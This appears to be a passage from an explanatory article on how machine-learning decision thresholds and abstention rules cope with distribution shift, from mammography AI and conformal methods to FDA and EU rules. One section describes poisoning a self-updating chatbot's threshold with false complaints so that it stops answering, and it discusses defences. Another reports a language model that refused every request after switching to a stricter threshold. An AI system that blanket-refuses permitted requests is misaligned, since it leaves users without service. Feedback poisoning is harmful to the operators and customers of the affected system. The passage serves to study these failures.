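| GE Healthcare | UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On the Giotto machine, the old threshold had become almost useless. After alignment, the index was 0.651, which corresponds to about 83% sensitivity and specificity if the two are equal. On the other machines, the shift had exchanged one kind of error for the other, so alignment largely restored the intended balance but hardly changed the index. A program with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has the same index as one with 80% of each, but it sends many more healthy women for tests.

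Alignment corrected the shift with data from as few as 250 women, and with 500 the results were close to the best possible. Many screening sites see 500 women within days. Alignment also preserves the meaning of the scores, which a new threshold alone does not. On the Giotto machine, it cut the calibration error from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original machine.

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software upgrade by sharpening the images. The balance recovered quickly when they refitted the alignment on the latest two weeks of scans. This resembles what happened in Aberdeen, though the upgrade was artificial and the researchers used a simple network they had built themselves. Some of them worked for Kheiron, the company that developed Mia.

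In all these tests, the network ranked cases about as well on the new machines as on the old one. Alignment keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot help if the network ranks cases less well on a new machine.

### A new scanner or an outbreak?

Alignment forces the new scores to look like the old ones, even if more patients really are ill. Suppose that a clinic's program refers 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones to a doctor, and that an outbreak raises the share of ill patients from 10% to 40%:

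| Per 1,000 patients | Before the outbreak | Outbreak, scores left alone | Outbreak, scores aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Referred | 180 | 420 | 180 |
| Ill and referred | 90 | 360 | at most 180 |

The aligned program refers 18% of patients, as it did before, so it misses at least 220 ill people instead of 40.

Correcting for prevalence is the better method, and it can work without labels too. If the program now refers 42% of patients, the new share of ill patients, *x*, must satisfy 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.42, so *x* is 40%. Alexandari and colleagues use a more refined estimate, the prevalence that makes the whole set of new scores most likely. They correct each patient's probability accordingly, then use the corrected probabilities to work out which abstentions would most improve the clinic's chosen measure. Raising sensitivity at 90% specificity, for example,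 may require abstaining on very different patients than raising the AUC would.

If a new scanner had caused the extra referrals, this correction would adjust for an outbreak that did not exist and raise every patient's probability of illness. Alignment and prevalence correction can therefore lead to opposite changes from the same scores, and the scores alone may not show which change is right.

When the condition is common, a few labels can show whether the scanner or an outbreak is responsible. Among 50 randomly chosen patients, doctors would expect to find about five ill people if it were the scanner and about 20 if it were an outbreak. In cancer screening, a sample of 50 women would probably include no cancers, so the hospital has to look at other evidence, such as the upgrade dates and human recall rates that helped explain the jumps in Aberdeen.

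Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that people can look for other causes. They also recommend monitoring patients' ages and other characteristics. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can resample the old cases to match it before aligning the scores.

In tests by Saeed and colleagues, detectors that tracked a model's confidence or the unfamiliarity of its inputs flagged at most 1% of prevalence changes. A test that tracked how often the model gave each answer caught 95% of them for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 cases. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the intended 5%.

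### Adaptive conformal inference

A system can adjust itself continuously when outcomes arrive soon after each decision. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) builds on conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers. A number called α controls the size of the set. It is the probability that the next set would omit the right answer if the new cases resembled the old ones. Lowering α makes the sets larger, so a system that answers only when the set contains a single candidate will abstain more often.

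After each case, the method updates α:

α(next) = α + γ × (target − error),

where the error is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size that engineers choose. With a target of 5% and a γ of 0.01:

- after an error, α changes by 0.01 × (0.05 − 1) = −0.0095;
- after a correct case, α changes by 0.01 × (0.05 − 0) = +0.0005.

One error lowers α as much as 19 correct cases raise it, so α stays level only if one case in 20 is an error. If errors become more common, α falls and the system abstains more.

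Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run error rate approaches the target however the data change. If α starts at 5%, the two differ by at most (0.95 + γ)/(γ*T*) after *T* cases, or 96/*T* in this example. This limit is almost ten percentage points after 1,000 cases and about one point after 10,000.

A larger γ shortens the wait but makes the system erratic. With a γ of 0.1, a single error would push α from 0.05 to −0.045. The method includes every possible answer in the set whenever α is below zero, so the system would abstain on about the next nine cases.

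The method was tested on the daily volatility of share prices, with a target miss rate of 10% and a γ of 0.005. For some shares, a fixed α missed far more often than intended for long periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version stayed near its target on all 12 shares. Share prices suit the method unusually well because the true volatility is available every day at no cost.

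The guarantee covers only the average error rate over time. A system that gets 950 cases right and then 50 wrong in a row still meets a 5% error target. It can also meet the target while having a much higher error rate for a minority of customers.

The guarantee also does not limit selective risk. A set that contains every possible answer always includes the right one. On a yes-or-no question, all errors therefore occur on cases with smaller sets, which are the cases the system answers. As with conformal abstention, the error rate among those answers can be well above the target.

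*Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by updating the threshold only after cases that the system answers. In the paper's experiments, the error rate among those cases stayed close to the target, while the older method's error rate exceeded it. But if a run of errors tightens the threshold so far that the system answers nothing, the threshold never updates again and the system abstains forever. The paper proves that any rule that gives useful answers and limits errors on all possible data carries this risk. Humbert and colleagues found that this seldom happens and recommend restarting the method with the data collected so far if it does.

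### When outcomes are missing

Many systems learn the outcome of only some cases. The bank receives the clerk's reading of every refused cheque but hears nothing about most of the booked ones. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the strictest form of this problem, in which a system never learns whether any of its own answers was right. The method occasionally picks a case at random, requests the right answer instead of giving one, and uses these cases to estimate how well every candidate threshold would have done.

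For *T* cases, the method queries a share of roughly 1/∛*T*, which is 10% of 1,000 cases but 1% of a million. The gap between guaranteed and target performance shrinks at the same rate. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing cleverly which cases to query cannot improve the guarantee if the data may change in the worst possible way.

A lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) gives a method for systems that, like the lender's, receive no outcome when they abstain. It combines many weighted candidate rules. If the rules that call for abstaining hold more than a share ρ of the total weight, the system abstains and leaves the weights unchanged. Otherwise it answers, receives the outcome and updates the weights.

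Someone has to choose ρ, which determines how much higher the limits on errors and abstentions are than for a system that sees every outcome. The limit on errors is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ) and the limit on abstentions by 1/ρ. At a ρ of 0.5, both limits double. At 0.1, the limit on errors rises by only 11%, but the limit on abstentions is ten times as high. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a related setting in which the system receives only partial feedback.

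### When outcomes are false

Anyone who can influence the reported outcomes can move a threshold that updates from them. In the example with a 5% target and a γ of 0.01, six consecutive false error reports would push α from 0.05 to −0.007, and the system would stop answering. A competitor could do this to a shop's chatbot by complaining about good answers.

When customers don't report errors, the method loosens the threshold too much. Customers may keep quiet, for example, if the bank credits them with too much money for a cheque. If the bank hears about only half of its errors, the method holds the reported error rate at 5% while the true rate settles at 10%.

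Even random mistakes in the reports make the system too cautious, because correct cases greatly outnumber errors and most false reports therefore describe correct cases as errors. If the target error rate is 5% and 2% of all reports are wrong, the true error rate settles at about 3%. If 5% of the reports are wrong, the false reports alone reach the 5% target, and the system keeps tightening until it makes no errors. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) shows this effect on photographs in 100 categories. As more reports were corrupted, the prediction sets became larger and less useful.

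They propose two defences. One rejects reports that cannot be true. For instance, a set that contains every possible answer cannot have missed the right one, so the system can ignore a complaint that it did. This would let the shop's chatbot recover after the six false complaints, but would not have stopped them. The other tries to offset the false reports, and its guarantee depends on how well it does so.

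### SHIFT-JEV switches to a stricter threshold

SHIFT-JEV, which Saeed and colleagues published in October 2026, is a more cautious design that chooses its thresholds before conditions change. It certifies one threshold on familiar data and another on two datasets that stand in for unfamiliar data. When its detectors raise an alarm, it uses the stricter of the two thresholds. An alarm can therefore make the system abstain more but never less, which also limits what an attacker can achieve by triggering one.

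The researchers ran 50 simulated streams for each kind of change and counted how many exceeded the 10% target error rate after it. They compared SHIFT-JEV with a system that kept a single threshold, using two sizes of the language model Qwen3:

| Cases after the change | Smaller model, one threshold | Smaller model, SHIFT-JEV | Larger model, one threshold | Larger model, SHIFT-JEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
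| Exam questions on many subjects | 98% | 44% | 100% | 84% |
| The same tasks with reworded options | 60% | 36% | 8% | 2% |
| News stories mostly on a few topics | 6% | 4% | 20% | 0% |
| Requests that often fit none of the options | 20% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The switch usually helped, but on the exam questions the larger model still missed its target in 84% of the streams. Its errors there had high confidence scores, so a stricter threshold on the same score removes them slowly. In the last row, the smaller model answered fewer requests after the switch but was no more accurate on those it still answered, while the larger model refused every request.

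Much of the benefit may come from the stricter threshold rather than the timing. In a separate set of 27 tests per model, SHIFT-JEV exceeded the target four times with the smaller model and six times with the larger one. Applying the stricter threshold to every case reduced these counts to three and two, but the larger model then answered 53% of the shifted cases instead of 60%. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after the experiment and want others to confirm it.

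### Can abstention cope with any shift?

SHIFT-JEV has no guarantee for changes that its designers did not foresee. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove that a guarantee is possible if the system can examine a batch of new cases, without their answers, before it decides which to refuse. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the old, labelled cases.
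2. Look for a rival classifier that agrees with it on the old cases but disagrees on many of the new ones.
3. Refuse every case on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rival remains.

The old data don't favor either classifier, so the system has no basis for answering where they disagree. With enough data, the method makes few errors on the new cases and abstains on few cases like the old ones, even if an attacker who knows the classifier picks the new cases.

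The method needs a batch to catch such an attacker, who could find one image that the classifier gets wrong and submit it thousands of times. Each copy looks normal by itself, but the cluster is suspicious. A system that must decide each case on arrival can use the method only afterward, for example by checking the day's images every night.

Under the guarantee, the refusal rate on new cases can be as high as the rate on old cases plus the distance between the two sources, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). If the system refuses 1% of old cases and the distance is 0.3, it may refuse up to 31% of new ones, and if the distance is 1, it may refuse all of them.

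The main result also assumes that some classifier of the chosen type is always right on both old and new data. If the best one is wrong 1% of the time, the combined rate of errors and refusals that a method can guarantee is on the order of √0.01, or 10%. The correct answer for each input must also stay the same, so the method could handle new kinds of indecent image but not a new law on which images are illegal.

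In a small demonstration, Goldwasser and colleagues tested a version of the method on handwritten letters. They trained the classifier on lower-case letters and added capitals to the new cases. The system was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it refused were capitals.

They also warn against using the method to excuse poor data. Commercial programs that guess gender from a face have been very inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because developers trained them on light-skinned faces. A system that declined to classify these people would make fewer errors but serve them worse. The researchers prefer collecting more diverse data, or not using machine learning for the task.

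*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to systems that take many actions in a row by imitating an expert. For example, a car could learn from complete recordings of drivers in one city and, in another city, from dashcam footage that does not show how the drivers steered. The algorithm selects several driving policies that all fit the recordings from the first city. In the second city, the car follows one of these policies until another would act differently, and then stops. The number of policies the algorithm needs does not grow with the length of the journey.

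The theory includes only the harm before the stop. That is reasonable for a warehouse robot, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction can cause harm afterwards, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

All these methods change how a system behaves after someone has approved it. In the United States, a medical device maker ordinarily needs separate authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. Alternatively, it can use a *predetermined change control plan*, which allows manufacturers to make "preapproved modifications", according to *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a guide from the law firm Foley. Another law firm, Knobbe, says the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will assess them.

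The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updated a December 2024 version. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that it covers all three main routes by which devices reach the market and sets out when a change still needs a new application. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it risks having the FDA reject its plan.

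A plan for the cut-off of a mammography program might contain entries like these:

| Part of the plan | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | A new cut-off after a change of X-ray machine or software |
| Data | 500 recent screens, and 100 known cancers from the same type of machine |
| Test before release | At least 88% of the known cancers flagged, and at most 9% of women recalled |
| Approval | The manufacturer's safety manager and the hospital's lead radiologist |
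| If the test fails | People read every scan |
| Outside the plan | Clearing women without any human reading, if people now check every scan |

Other countries may adopt similar plans. An international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for them, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

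The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and asked for views on topics including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). The agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to state each system's accuracy in its instructions, design it so that people can oversee and override it, and monitor its performance in use. These systems include many medical devices and programs that assess people's credit.

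The Act has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", so they do not require a new assessment. Providers of such systems must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort the data the system later learns from. A threshold that updates itself using only accepted cases could cause this distortion.

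As passed in 2024, the Act applied most of these duties to listed uses, such as credit and employment, from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. When a provider must comply therefore depends on what happens to that amendment.

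### Cars and aircraft

Many countries, including the EU's members and Japan, approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. Under UN Regulation No. 156, the maker must check whether each software update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the maker needs their approval again before releasing the update.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. A company therefore does not need federal approval before changing when its cars brake or ask for help, although regulators can force a recall if the change makes the cars unsafe. States can add their own conditions, as California does for driverless cars.

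Aviation has stricter rules for changing a threshold. The rule that silenced the stall warning on Air France 447 below 60 knots was part of the aircraft's certified design, so changing such a threshold is a design change and needs approval from the aviation authority or an organization it has authorized. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in use, because the usual assurance methods depend on testing a design that will not change.

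### Should regulators approve the number or the procedure?

Approving a fixed threshold lets inspectors verify that every hospital uses it, and it means the pre-launch evidence applies to the threshold used on patients. It also prevents anyone from quietly loosening the threshold, as British police chiefs did with theirs for face searches.

But a system's behaviour can change while its threshold stays the same. In Aberdeen, Mia's recall rate roughly tripled after the X-ray upgrades, though neither the program nor the threshold had changed. Limits on results, such as the recall rate and the share of known cancers flagged, fit the purpose better than limits on how far the threshold may move. The vendor's threshold for upgraded machines was 0.4319, almost four times the preset 0.1117, so a plan that allowed changes of up to 50% would have blocked it.

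Those limits should be relative to the performance the regulator originally approved. If a plan lets each update lose one percentage point of sensitivity compared with the previous version, ten updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking the plan.

A threshold that changes after every case is harder to approve. Two patients with the same score could get different decisions on the same day, and an inspector would have to reconstruct the threshold at the time of each decision to find out why. In cancer screening, updating after every case has little advantage over re-tuning in batches with a person's approval each time, because the outcomes needed for an update can take years to arrive. Updating after every case makes more sense where outcomes arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm, such as in sorting customers' emails.

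Approval tests can also give wrong results. SHIFT-JEV accepts an update to its model only if the new version does significantly better on 80 held-out cases and loses at most five percentage points of accuracy on older tasks. With the smaller model, this test accepted every useful update and rejected every useless one. With the larger model, it rejected an update for financial news in all three runs, even though accuracy had risen by 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Eighty cases were too few to confirm an improvement that small. A regulator that requires proof from a sample of that size would block many changes that make a system safer.
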